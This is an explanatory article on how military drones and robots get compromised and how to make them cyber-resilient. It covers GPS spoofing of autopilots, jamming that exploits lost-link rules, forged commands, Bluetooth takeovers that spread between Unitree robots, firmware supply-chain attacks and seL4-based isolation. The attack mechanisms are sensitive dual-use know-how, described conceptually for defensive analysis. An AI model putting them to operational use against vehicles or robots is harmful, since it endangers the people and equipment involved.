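# Cyber-resilient military robots: how autonomous systems can resist compromise and defend other systems

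## What does it mean for a military robot to defend itself and other systems?

A military robot is an autonomous system, meaning a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts for some period without a person directing each step. Examples include drones, driverless trucks, crewless boats and some guided missiles. All of them are also cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, so an enemy who interferes with the software can interfere with the equipment. Cyber defence should keep the robot under its owner's control and able to carry on with its mission while someone attacks its computers. The robot may also help to protect other machines and networks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, observed in a 2018 review that most weapon systems are already cyber-physical and that a cyber attack on one could cost lives.

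### The parts of a drone and the ways into it

A platoon might send a small quadcopter to look for vehicles along a road. The developers of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, publish a typical design for this kind of drone, with two computers. The flight controller is a small board that keeps the drone in the air. The mission computer, which usually runs Linux, handles more demanding work such as computer vision.

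A drone flies by running a control loop many times a second. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, a magnetometer gives the heading, a barometer the height and a satellite receiver the position. *Chameleon* (2026), a study of how robotic vehicles can recover from attacks on their memory, describes the motion that the sensors capture as movement along three axes and rotation about each of them. The flight controller combines the readings into an estimate of the drone's state. A control routine then compares this estimate with the intended state, computes a correction and sends it to the motors. The basic loop does not check whether the readings are true.

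Perception software on the mission computer identifies objects in camera images, such as a truck or a wire to avoid, and a planner turns the task into a route. An internal bus, a set of wires that several devices share, carries messages between the computers, the sensors and the motor controllers. A radio connects the drone to the ground station, which is often a laptop. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes how the operator uses the station to set waypoints, speed and altitude and to watch the drone's position and battery. The operator can also fly the drone by hand from there. A driverless truck has a drive controller instead of the quadcopter's flight controller, but most of the layout is the same.

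NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "attack surface" for the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or take data out. On the quadcopter, the mission computer is probably the worst of these points. PX4's *Companion Computers* explains that traffic between the ground and the flight controller usually passes through it, so an attacker who controls it would usually sit between the operator and the flight controller. The mission computer also runs the network drivers and vision code, which *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) classes among the less tested software on a drone.

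The bus creates a different problem because it connects harmless parts to critical ones. GAO notes that researchers who broke into a Jeep through an internet-connected component in 2015 could then reach its brakes. Extra hardware only partly helps. The research drone in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) carries two flight controllers with independent sensors, but one mission computer combines the readings. The second set of sensors protects against a false reading but not against a compromise of that computer.

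The ground station is part of a drone's attack surface. MAVLink, the message protocol that many drones use, defines more than 300 commands, and the PX4 autopilot software has about 200 settings that the ground station can change by radio, including how strongly the controller corrects an error. An attacker who controls the ground station can therefore do harm without breaking anything on the drone, by sending commands that are well formed and correctly authenticated. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a command that opens the parachute while the drone is still climbing.

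Attackers can also get in through routes that do not appear on the plan. *Resilience in the Face of Cyberattacks* (Crossett, 2019), a set of principles for military systems from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists maintenance laptops, links that report a machine's health, and the factory that made the components.

### What an attacker wants

Security engineers usually sort attacks by whether they damage a system's availability (it works when its users need it), integrity (nobody has altered it without authority) or confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its data). For a robot, it helps to sort attacks more concretely, by what the attacker wants to achieve.

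An attacker's simplest aim is to stop the robot by jamming its radio or crashing it. A more ambitious attacker wants to steer it on a mission of their own choosing. An attacker can also deceive the robot by giving it false information about the world, while its software keeps running and its operator remains nominally in charge. Crossett gives an example from industrial control in which someone changes a temperature reading, the controller switches on an unneeded heater, and the equipment overheats. An attacker may also want to learn from the robot, since the quadcopter's memory and video can reveal what its owners are looking for and perhaps where they launched it. Finally, an attacker may use the robot to reach other systems. GAO warned that the networks connecting weapons also give attackers a path from one system to another.

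The last two aims are hard to defend against because an attacker achieves them best when the robot works normally. A drone that completes its survey and lands on time may have been sending its video to the enemy throughout. NIST counts unauthorised use of a system as a harm even when it disrupts nothing, and notes that some effects are discovered only after long observation or forensic analysis.

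In their chapter *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory list four means available to the enemy: physical destruction, jamming, misleading information and, "perhaps, most dangerously", malware on the robot itself. They offer no measurements for that ranking, but it is plausible because malware in the right place can serve all five aims, while a jammer mainly stops things from working.

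### Integrity, compromise and resilience

A robot has integrity if no one has altered its software, data or commands without authority. It is compromised if an attacker controls or has altered some part of its software, data or cryptographic keys. The two states are near opposites, but a robot with its integrity intact is not necessarily safe.

Checking a robot's code is necessary, but it misses attacks that arrive through the robot's sensors or its legitimate chain of command. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite navigation signals, a quadcopter will end up in the wrong place even if every program on board is exactly what its makers installed. If an enemy compromises the ground station, the quadcopter's unaltered software will obey commands the enemy sends from there.

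Cyber resilience is the ability to keep performing a mission during a cyber attack and to recover afterwards. NIST's 2021 guidance defines it more fully as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adverse conditions. Resilience differs from keeping attackers out because it starts from the assumption that the system's boundary has failed. NIST states that a sophisticated adversary will get in and may stay. Crossett reaches the same conclusion because military equipment can stay in service for decades against very capable opponents.

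This assumption changes what counts as a good design. NIST allows less critical parts to be sacrificed to contain an attack, so a resilient quadcopter might shut down its mission computer, lose its camera and advanced route-finding, and fly home on the flight controller alone. This would count as a failure if the only goal were protection, since the attacker got in and the survey stopped, but it is at least a partial success in terms of resilience. Whether it is a full success depends on whether the mission was to bring back the pictures or the drone.

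NIST's guidance applies to office networks as well as weapons, and an intruder in an office network may lie hidden for months. A small drone's flight is far shorter, but persistence still matters because malware may be on board before take-off. Crossett warns against assuming that a system is clean merely because it is far from any enemy when it starts work.

### Four duties

A military robot that defends itself and other systems has four duties: to resist break-ins, detect them, keep working and recover, and help protect others. The first three closely resemble official descriptions. GAO describes the defender's task as protecting, detecting, and responding or recovering. The US military calls resilience in weapons "cyber survivability", meaning the ability to prevent, mitigate, recover from and adapt to harmful cyber events. NIST treats this as conceptually identical to its own term for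 resilience.

A robot does not always have to perform these duties in sequence. NIST points out that many resilience techniques do not depend on detecting an attack first. For example, a machine that regularly restores its software from a clean copy removes some intruders it never detected. The duties can also conflict. Crossett recommends simple designs because engineers can verify them, but he also recommends mixing different hardware and software so that an attacker needs several methods instead of one. He acknowledges that these recommendations conflict and that no single balance suits every system.

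A robot can perform the first three duties solely to protect itself. The fourth, helping to protect others, requires communication, trust between machines and some authority to act beyond the robot's own hull. At a minimum, the robot should not become the enemy's route into every system it communicates with.

### Three meanings of "defending other systems"

Writers use the phrase "defend itself and other systems" to mean quite different things. In the narrowest use, the defender is a defensive agent, and the "other systems" are the computers of the robot it runs on. A defensive agent is software on a machine that detects attacks, chooses a response and carries it out. For example, an agent on a quadcopter's mission computer defends its host by shutting down a corrupted video program. Kott and Stump limit destructive actions, such as deleting software, to the computer the agent runs on.

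In a wider sense, defence also includes robots that check and warn one another. For example, one drone might detect that its neighbour's reported position is impossible and tell the others to disregard it. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, imagines agents sending each other requests to close a connection or supply replacement software. He also notes that each message may reveal the agent to the malware it is trying to find, so in some conditions the agent has to work alone.

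In the widest sense, a military robot defends a whole network and may have no body. Kott and Stump describe "cyber robots", programs that reside in computers and networks and protect communications, information or electronic devices. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018), from a NATO research group, allows for both agents that stay with one system and agents that patrol a network. In an article from about the same time, the European Defence Agency wrote that autonomous systems need cyber resilience and that autonomous agents are becoming a means of providing it.

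The distinction matters for judging evidence. A program's success against intruders in a simulated office network is weak evidence that a drone can protect its own flight controller. Success at either task would not show that a group of drones can warn one another without spreading false alarms.

### Why the defender may have to be on board

In most organisations, sensors on each machine send data to a central office, where specialists with powerful tools look for malware and send back a remedy. Kott and Stump argue that this arrangement fails on the battlefield. They consider a robot, or any other networked device, with at least one computer that is compromised or suspected of being so. Its communications may be poor or absent because the enemy is jamming them or the unit is keeping radio silence to avoid being found. Any soldiers nearby lack the skill or time to do the specialists' work.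 So software on the device has to defend it, mostly without human guidance.

Kott's later account adds two reasons that do not depend on jamming. Capable malware may cut the link to the remote centre early on, or fake it so that the centre keeps receiving reassuring reports. Some responses are also needed within seconds or less, which is too fast for a human team even over a perfect connection. In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) add that the number of connected devices on the battlefield is growing faster than the number of experts available to look after them.

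The argument is sound within limits, but Kott is an author of nearly every paper that makes it, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Kott and Stump also call centralised defence "infeasible" under these constraints, whereas the NATO group's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) calls it "often infeasible". The weaker claim is better. Kott himself wants centralised and onboard defence to coexist, with a clear protocol for handing over responsibility, because a good remote centre will be more capable than anything on the vehicle.

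Jamming, radio silence and lack of time show that some defence must be on board, but they do not show that it must be an intelligent agent that plans and learns. Software that confines a break-in to one program also runs on board, as does a simple backup controller, and neither needs to outwit an attacker.

### What was forecast in 2019, and what has happened

Several of Kott and Stump's premises were predictions. They expected intelligent machines to be everywhere on the battlefield, the enemy to interfere constantly with communications, and malware to infiltrate the machines. They said the agents that would fight this malware did not yet exist.

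The first prediction has held up, at least for machines in general. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, though these machines are not necessarily autonomous.

Radio interference is also routine now, and *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes both sides using it against drones. Jamming does not always work, however. According to the officials and experts in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026), Kyiv needs roughly twice as many jammers as before to stop each upgraded Shahed, a Russian attack drone. Drones can also avoid radio by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which offers no signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

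Controlling a drone through a cable weakens the part of the argument that depends on jamming and radio silence, but not the rest. Malware on the drone could still falsify the data sent along the cable, and the pilot at the other end is unlikely to be a malware analyst.

Autonomy has meanwhile made compromise more dangerous. Kott and Stump assumed that people would control munitions because armies would respect a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment describes drones that can complete a combat mission after jamming has cut the link to the operator. A person may well have chosen the target beforehand, but if such a drone is compromised, nobody can call it back during the last stretch of its flight.

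Théron and Kott (2019) also predicted autonomous malware, which would choose its own actions inside a military system. Heavy jamming does not confirm that prediction. In 2023, Kott was still describing the agents meant to oppose such malware mostly in the future tense.

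## How have drones and robots been taken over, misled or captured?

Public accounts of attacks on drones and robots use the word "hack" for very different events. In one case, insurgents only watched a drone's video. In another, Iran ended up with an American stealth drone, and the two countries give contradictory accounts of how. Grouping attacks by how the attacker got in is more useful, because each route needs a different defence.

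### Radio links

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal article *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from Predators, the large remotely piloted aircraft that the United States used for surveillance and air strikes. According to the article, they regularly captured the feeds with ordinary software that cost as little as $25.95. The militants could therefore see where an aircraft was looking for them.

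The interception is well established because senior US defence and intelligence officials described it to the newspaper. Calling it a "hack" is more doubtful. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected that the fighters had received a transmission, which is far from commandeering an armed aircraft. The Predators' transmissions were not kept confidential, but the pilots kept control of the drones.

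The Predator's video link was not encrypted. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a commentary on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, suggests three probable reasons: the difficulty of encrypting video when engineers designed the drone, key management, and cost. Key management is difficult because everyone entitled to watch, including troops in the field, needs the right key, and the loss of one receiver can mean changing the keys on many others. The commentary also cites a CBS News report that the Pentagon had known of the problem for at least ten years.

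The US military discovered the interception in 2008, but encrypting the whole fleet of Predators and larger Reapers probably took until 2014, according to Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019).

Iran later claimed to have done much more than intercept video. Bellingcat quotes Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, as saying that seven or eight drones over Syria and Iraq had come under Iranian control. The Iranian news agency Fars published what it presented as a drone's video feed, followed by pictures of a drone crash-landing and of an air strike destroying it. Such footage might show that Iran had received a drone's video, as the Iraqi fighters had, but it cannot show who was controlling the drone.

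A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" gave Laichter and Moroziuk a clearer account of forged commands. He runs an electronic warfare unit of the 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, and said his soldiers pose as the operator to send Russian drones false commands. For a time they exploited a command for reconnecting a drone to its controller. The drone dropped its link, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground.

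The unit was describing its own success, and the account omits the number of drones and the model, but it is plausible. It describes an attack on integrity, because the drone obeyed someone who had no authority over it. The obvious missing defence is command authentication, a cryptographic check that a message comes from someone who holds the right secret key, though the drone may have had a flawed version of this check. Secret's use of the past tense suggests that the Russians have since fixed the weakness.

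### Navigation signals

Jamming drowns out the signals a receiver needs, while spoofing supplies false signals that the receiver accepts as real. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, broadcasts open signals for civilian users and encrypted ones for the military. In 2012, the open signals contained no proof that they came from a satellite.

In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their University of Texas team tested this weakness. The US Department of Homeland Security invited them to White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012 to try their spoofer on a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long of the kind that police forces used. The team owned the drone and had not modified it. It hovered autonomously at about 60 feet while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop about 620 metres away.

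The false signals immediately took over the GPS receiver and then made it report that the drone was moving. The autopilot responded correctly to this false information. If spoofing adds an error *d* to the drone's estimated position, the autopilot holds the *estimate* at the commanded point, so the real drone drifts to that point minus *d*. When the receiver reported that the drone was climbing, the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control.

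The Hornet Mini descended even though it measured its height with an altimeter rather than GPS. Its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict where the drone would be a moment later, and this was enough to corrupt the height estimate. A second sensor gives little protection if the software still combines a false reading with the true one.

Shepard and colleagues claim only short-term control in three dimensions, over a drone whose true position they knew. They write that it is easy to make a drone crash with a spoofer but hard to steer it precisely, because the attacker has to track its real position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react. They thought a spoofer as good as theirs was orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer, though more than 100 university researchers could probably have built one with a year of work. A cheap commercial signal simulator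 would have been enough to confuse a drone.

The drone was vulnerable because civilian GPS signals carried no digital signature and it had no way to detect the deception and switch to a mode that did not use GPS. The team wanted the government to require spoof-resistant navigation on civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds, except those used for recreation. That rule would not have covered the Hornet Mini they brought down, which weighed about 10 pounds.

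The Texas team had in mind the more famous case of the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone that Iran captured in December 2011 with only minor damage to its undercarriage. Shepard and colleagues attribute the drone to the CIA. An anonymous Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran with its navigation system showing it near its base in Afghanistan. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) places the supposed hijack near the city of Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border, but still calls the capture a mystery.

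The main objection is that the aircraft should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. An expert in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the beast?* said encryption would make a takeover far more complicated. The engineer said his team had simplified the task by choosing a landing place at the same altitude as the Afghan base, and had learned from less advanced drones that Iran had captured or shot down earlier. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", but they mention a conjecture under which the claims could be true: if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civilian GPS when it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones.

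Outside opinion was divided at the time. *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (Goldsmith, 2011) gives the engineer's account of the hijacking, which the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith doubted. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) judged such a hijacking much harder than Iran implied but not implausible. WIRED had interviewed Humphreys of the Texas team, so its view is not independent of the team's. According to SecurityWeek, the US Air Force said that it knew why the drone came down and that Iran's military had nothing to do with it, but did not give the cause.

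Iran certainly captured the drone, but it is unclear how. The Iranian account relies on one anonymous engineer, and the American account relies on an undisclosed investigation. We therefore can't say with confidence which defence was missing. If the engineer was right, the weak point was probably the drone's behaviour after losing its link, when it trusted a position that it could not check. If the Air Force was right and the drone simply failed, it still came down nearly whole in Iran, where engineers set about copying it.

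### Jamming in Ukraine and the move to on-board autonomy

An enemy can also use ordinary jamming to exploit a drone's planned response to a lost signal. Some Russian drones fly on when they lose the signal, and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable connection. Secret told Laichter and Moroziuk that his soldiers jam a drone of the second kind until it turns back, stop until it comes forward again, and repeat this until it runs out of fuel. They can do this without altering its software or forging a command because they have worked out the sensible safety rule it follows.

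Jamming also changes where drones fly. Secret showed the journalists maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment, and the later paths avoid the position. Such detours shorten a drone's effective range.

Jamming has limits against the Shahed, however. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports what Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said after an attack on 2 December 2026 that involved 29 jet-powered drones and killed nine people. He said that Kyiv has two "domes" of interference, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control, and that neither can bring a Shahed down or send it to a chosen place. Shaheds normally search for a target after losing remote guidance, but he said that on that day they used a different program and struck more or less anywhere.

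Beskrestnov inferred the randomness from where the drones fell, and he has a stake in the domes' reputation. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* gives the same account, but also uses him as its source. His statement that jamming cannot down a Shahed does not necessarily conflict with Secret's stories, because Secret described drones that rely on an operator or retreat when they lose the signal.

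Jamming gave the Russian and Ukrainian armies a strong reason to have drones make more decisions on board. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) listed getting round electronic warfare among the main benefits that both countries hoped to gain from drones with machine learning, along with needing fewer operators and choosing targets faster. By October 2026, some Gerans (Russia's name for its Shaheds) could find their way by comparing the ground with stored pictures, which makes them less dependent on satellites, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). Another optical system, Susanin, does not react to Ukrainian jamming, but Beskrestnov wrote in a Facebook post that 24 Канал reported in December that it was still in field trials and not very accurate.

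A drone that navigates by pictures replaces one outside source of information with two others, its camera and its stored map. Bad pictures or a map altered before launch could mislead it. If it also uses a learned model to pick out targets, an enemy can look for inputs that make the model err. These functions also add code that can contain flaws. These risks are inferred from the design, and public evidence from Ukraine shows inaccurate navigation more clearly than it shows anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

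Some makers have looked for a different radio link instead of doing without one. In August 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a captured Russian drone with a camera, an AI computer and two modems for the mobile phone network. Defensemirror.com's *Ukraine Discovers Russian Drone Using Mobile Internet for Control* (2025) reports that the drone could send video to its operators and receive corrections from them through ordinary mobile base stations. This may get round a jammer aimed at the usual control frequencies, but it makes the link depend on a mobile network that, over Ukraine, belongs to companies on the Ukrainian side.

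### Captured drones

Ukraine learned about the modems by examining the drone. Most attack drones end their flights in enemy territory, so their designers should assume that the enemy will eventually examine one. An intact drone may reveal its components, its control program and perhaps a key that also works on other drones.

Russian forces have captured and dismantled a Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses to strike supply routes 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. They did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. If that is right, Ukraine lost an airframe and some electronics but kept the most valuable part from Russia. The report comes from the side that benefits from this claim, and outsiders would find it hard to verify what Russian engineers recovered.

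Drones can also carry malware that attacks the people who capture them. In 2025, Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* summarised reports that Ukrainian drones contained malware that could damage a computer's USB ports, block reprogramming or let Ukraine regain control of the drone remotely. A Forbes analysis, relayed in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture*, adds that the malware might reveal the location of a Russian operator using a captured drone.

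The evidence is thin. Xataka On traces the concern to a social media video that reportedly came from Russian sources, and the Forbes analyst writes "if successful" about the tactic. None of these reports names an infected Russian unit or gives the number of damaged machines. Malware that stops someone from reprogramming one drone also does much less than malware that spreads through an army's network.

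The idea is technically ordinary, though, and anyone who recovers drones has reason to take it seriously. Soldiers connect a captured drone to a computer to extract its data, which could expose the computer to whatever is on the drone. It is sensible to examine the drone on an isolated computer that its owners can do without. The same precaution makes sense for an army's own drones when they come back from a place where the enemy might have handled them.

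### Attacks on the suppliers of drones and their software

An attacker who reaches a supplier may be able to affect thousands of drones without approaching any of them. In July 2025 unknown hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", a Russian package of drone firmware (the software built into a device). According to an analysis published by Tufts University, a group called Russian Hackers for the Front released the package in 2023 for the DJI Mavic 3, a Chinese consumer quadcopter that both the Russian and Ukrainian armies fly. SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer* reports that the firmware makes drones more resistant to GPS spoofing and that almost 200,000 Russian drones had it by March 2025.

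The hackers displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the distribution system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers acknowledged both actions. They said the firmware was intact and the risk of hidden malicious code was "extremely low", but still told operators to disconnect their terminals. They later checked the firmware that users had installed in the week before the attack and found no changes, according to the Tufts analysis.

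Only the developers have vouched for that result, and they had every reason to reassure their users. By their account, the attack stopped operators from getting the software but did not alter it. An unnoticed change to the package would have been far worse, because operators would have willingly installed it as an update meant to make their drones safer from attack. The usual protection is a digital signature that the drone checks before accepting new firmware, made with a key that the distribution server does not hold. It is not clear from the public accounts whether 1001 had one. The server was also connected to the operators' screens, and that connection evidently needed better protection.

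Later the same month, Ukrainian military intelligence and two volunteer groups, the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance and BO Team, said they had attacked Gaskar Group, a Russian drone manufacturer. The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025) reports that the groups claimed to have copied and destroyed terabytes of technical data. They also said that thousands of drones would not reach the front, and that the attack had locked the company's doors, so staff had to set off a fire alarm to get out.

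Gaskar admitted an attempted attack but denied any serious disruption. The information security publication teiss noted that the hackers had posted samples of documents, but that nobody could independently verify how far the breach went. Some intrusion therefore seems likely. The attackers claim that the attack led to the loss of thousands of drones, but even if true, this would be lost production. Nobody has suggested that Gaskar drones already in service came under Ukrainian control.

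### Infection between commercial robots

The best-documented flaws are in commercial machines, because independent researchers can buy them, take them apart and publish what they find. The Chinese company Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots at prices that laboratories and some police forces can afford. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum believed this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

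The published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris said an attacker could do much more, such as hiding a program that sent out data and stopped the owner from installing new firmware. An infected robot could also look for nearby Unitree robots and infect them without human help. Because a robot can walk, it can carry the infection to machines that were initially out of radio range. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that the Nottinghamshire police in England had begun testing.

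The robots lacked two ordinary defences. They all relied on the same built-in keys, when each should have had its own secret key. The function that sets up the robot's network connection also had authority over the whole machine, so an error in this minor convenience exposed everything else.

Unitree's response was slow and then hard to interpret. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. In July it indicated that a fix might take years, and then it stopped replying, according to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, the security group that published one of the flaws. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! recorded that recent updates had not fixed the flaw it was tracking.

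The company also said, according to Pandaily, that its robots work offline by default and send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, when an owner connects them. Working offline is a weak defence because Bluetooth does not need the internet. The claim about data is disputed. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that he had found undisclosed transmissions to servers in China that could include sound and images.

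In February 2026, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported another flaw in Unitree's robots. An unauthorised person could alter the company's firmware updates, and the robots would accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model on sale, though there was no publicly documented way to get an altered update into Unitree's delivery process.

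In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new ways to take over the G1, one of which began over Bluetooth and could again spread from robot to robot. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that an attacker could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, tamper with its perception or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room, which showed that infection between robots is possible but gave little evidence of how fast it would move through a crowded warehouse. Neither set of researchers reported an outbreak among customers' machines.

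This time Unitree cooperated, fixing the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. He described the collaboration as close to ideal. The fix stopped strangers from using the cloud to unlock someone else's robot, but the underlying Bluetooth faults were in the robot itself. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm on 28 August that any released firmware had repaired them. Faults in the robots are harder to fix than faults in a company's own server, which it can correct quickly once it knows what to change, because each robot needs an update that its owner may never install.

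### How common are takeovers?

Jamming is routine in Ukraine, but public sources contain few confirmed takeovers of military robots. Even in the strongest cases, the Texas team attacked its own civilian drone under controlled conditions, Secret's unit made drones fall but did not fly them, and the RQ-170 may not have been taken over. Tests have gone further. A red team of hired attackers took over the Little Bird, an unmanned US helicopter, and GAO's auditors have described testers breaking into American weapon systems. These tests show that takeovers are possible, but not how often enemies carry them out.

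Secrecy and boasting distort the public count of these incidents in opposite directions. An air force that loses a drone to an enemy's commands has good reason to call it a malfunction, and the enemy will want to keep its method secret so that it can use it again. Thomas Withington, an analyst of electronic warfare, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", which gives those who have one a reason to keep quiet. But a government that wants to embarrass the United States, or a hacker group that wants to frighten a manufacturer, has reason to boast. The physical evidence may not settle the matter, because a drone that falls into a field may look much the same whether its battery failed, it lost its signal or someone commanded it to stop.

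The short list of takeovers therefore doesn't prove that military robots resist them well. Jamming is cheap and can work on many kinds of drone at once, while a takeover usually requires detailed knowledge of one model and may stop working after the next update. As long as jamming works, most attackers have little need for anything harder. That could change as more drones fly without a radio link or satellite navigation, because jamming does little against them and attackers would have more reason to target their software, stored maps and suppliers.

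## Can software be built so that a break-in cannot spread?

The researchers who broke into a Jeep and those who took over Unitree's robots all started from a minor function and gained control of the machine. Designers will probably never remove every flaw from a robot's software, but they can try to stop a flaw in one program from giving an attacker control of the rest. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made a well-documented attempt to do this on military vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

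HACMS relied on formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that software meets a written specification. Such a proof covers every input, not just those someone tried in a test, but it applies only to the properties in the specification and only if its assumptions hold.

### The helicopter before the changes

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Like the small quadcopter described earlier, it has a flight computer and a mission computer. In 2013 a red team hired by DARPA attacked the helicopter as Boeing had built it. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the engineers who rebuilt its software, report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised the helicopter within an hour.

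Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber attack, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*. The testers got in through configuration and memory faults that involved third-party components. The mission computer ran a single application of about 87,000 lines on Linux, with no barriers between its parts, so a break-in to one part could spread to the rest. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by the developers of the helicopter's new operating system, explains that the testers could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

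### A kernel with a proof

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that decides which other programs may use which memory and devices. A flaw in the kernel can defeat every barrier that depends on it. The engineers chose a microkernel called seL4 for the rebuilt mission computer. A microkernel only separates programs and controls how they communicate, leaving jobs such as file storage and networking to ordinary programs. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, few enough for a thorough proof.

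seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a record in the kernel that combines a reference to one object with the rights its holder has over that object. A program without a capability for another program cannot start it, stop it or read its memory. On a drone, the camera software might hold a capability to send messages to the program that manages the mission, and none for the memory that contains the encryption keys.

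The central proof about seL4 concerns functional correctness. The specification describes how the kernel should respond to every request, and the proof shows that the C code never does anything else. A compiler still has to translate that code into machine code, and Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, thinks the compiler the team uses probably contains bugs. For some processors the team has therefore proved the translation correct as well. The result is a chain:

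behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the specification

The sign ⊆ means that everything on its left is also on its right. With this chain, the team can prove security properties about the specification, which is simpler than the code, and conclude that they also hold for the running kernel.

One of these properties is integrity. The proof shows that no program can alter data unless an access policy, which lists what each program may do to the others, allows it. Suppose the policy lets program A send messages to program B but do nothing else to it. An attacker who takes over A completely can change A itself, B's message buffer and whether B is running or waiting, but nothing else in the system. A related proof shows that A can never acquire more rights than the policy allows.

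The confidentiality proof shows that no program can learn about another's data or activity unless the policy allows information to flow between them. This is harder to guarantee than integrity, because a program can leak information without sending a message. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers leaks through data stored in the kernel but not leaks through timing. A hostile program might, for example, infer something about another program from how quickly their shared processor responds.

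seL4 enforces the access policy it is given, even if that policy is wrong. If an engineer mistakenly gives the camera software access to the motors, seL4 will allow it. A running seL4 system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so the HACMS team did not set them up by hand. They modeled the components and connections, and their tools generated the configuration from that model, along with proofs that the configuration kept to the model's boundaries.

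Nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team completed the main proof in 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. The Foundation exists to promote seL4, but it also reports defects in unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel and the support for virtual machines on Intel processors.

### Rebuilding the helicopter in four steps

Because verifying all of the helicopter's software would have cost too much, engineers tried to arrange it so that most of it did not need to be trustworthy. The seL4 developers compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

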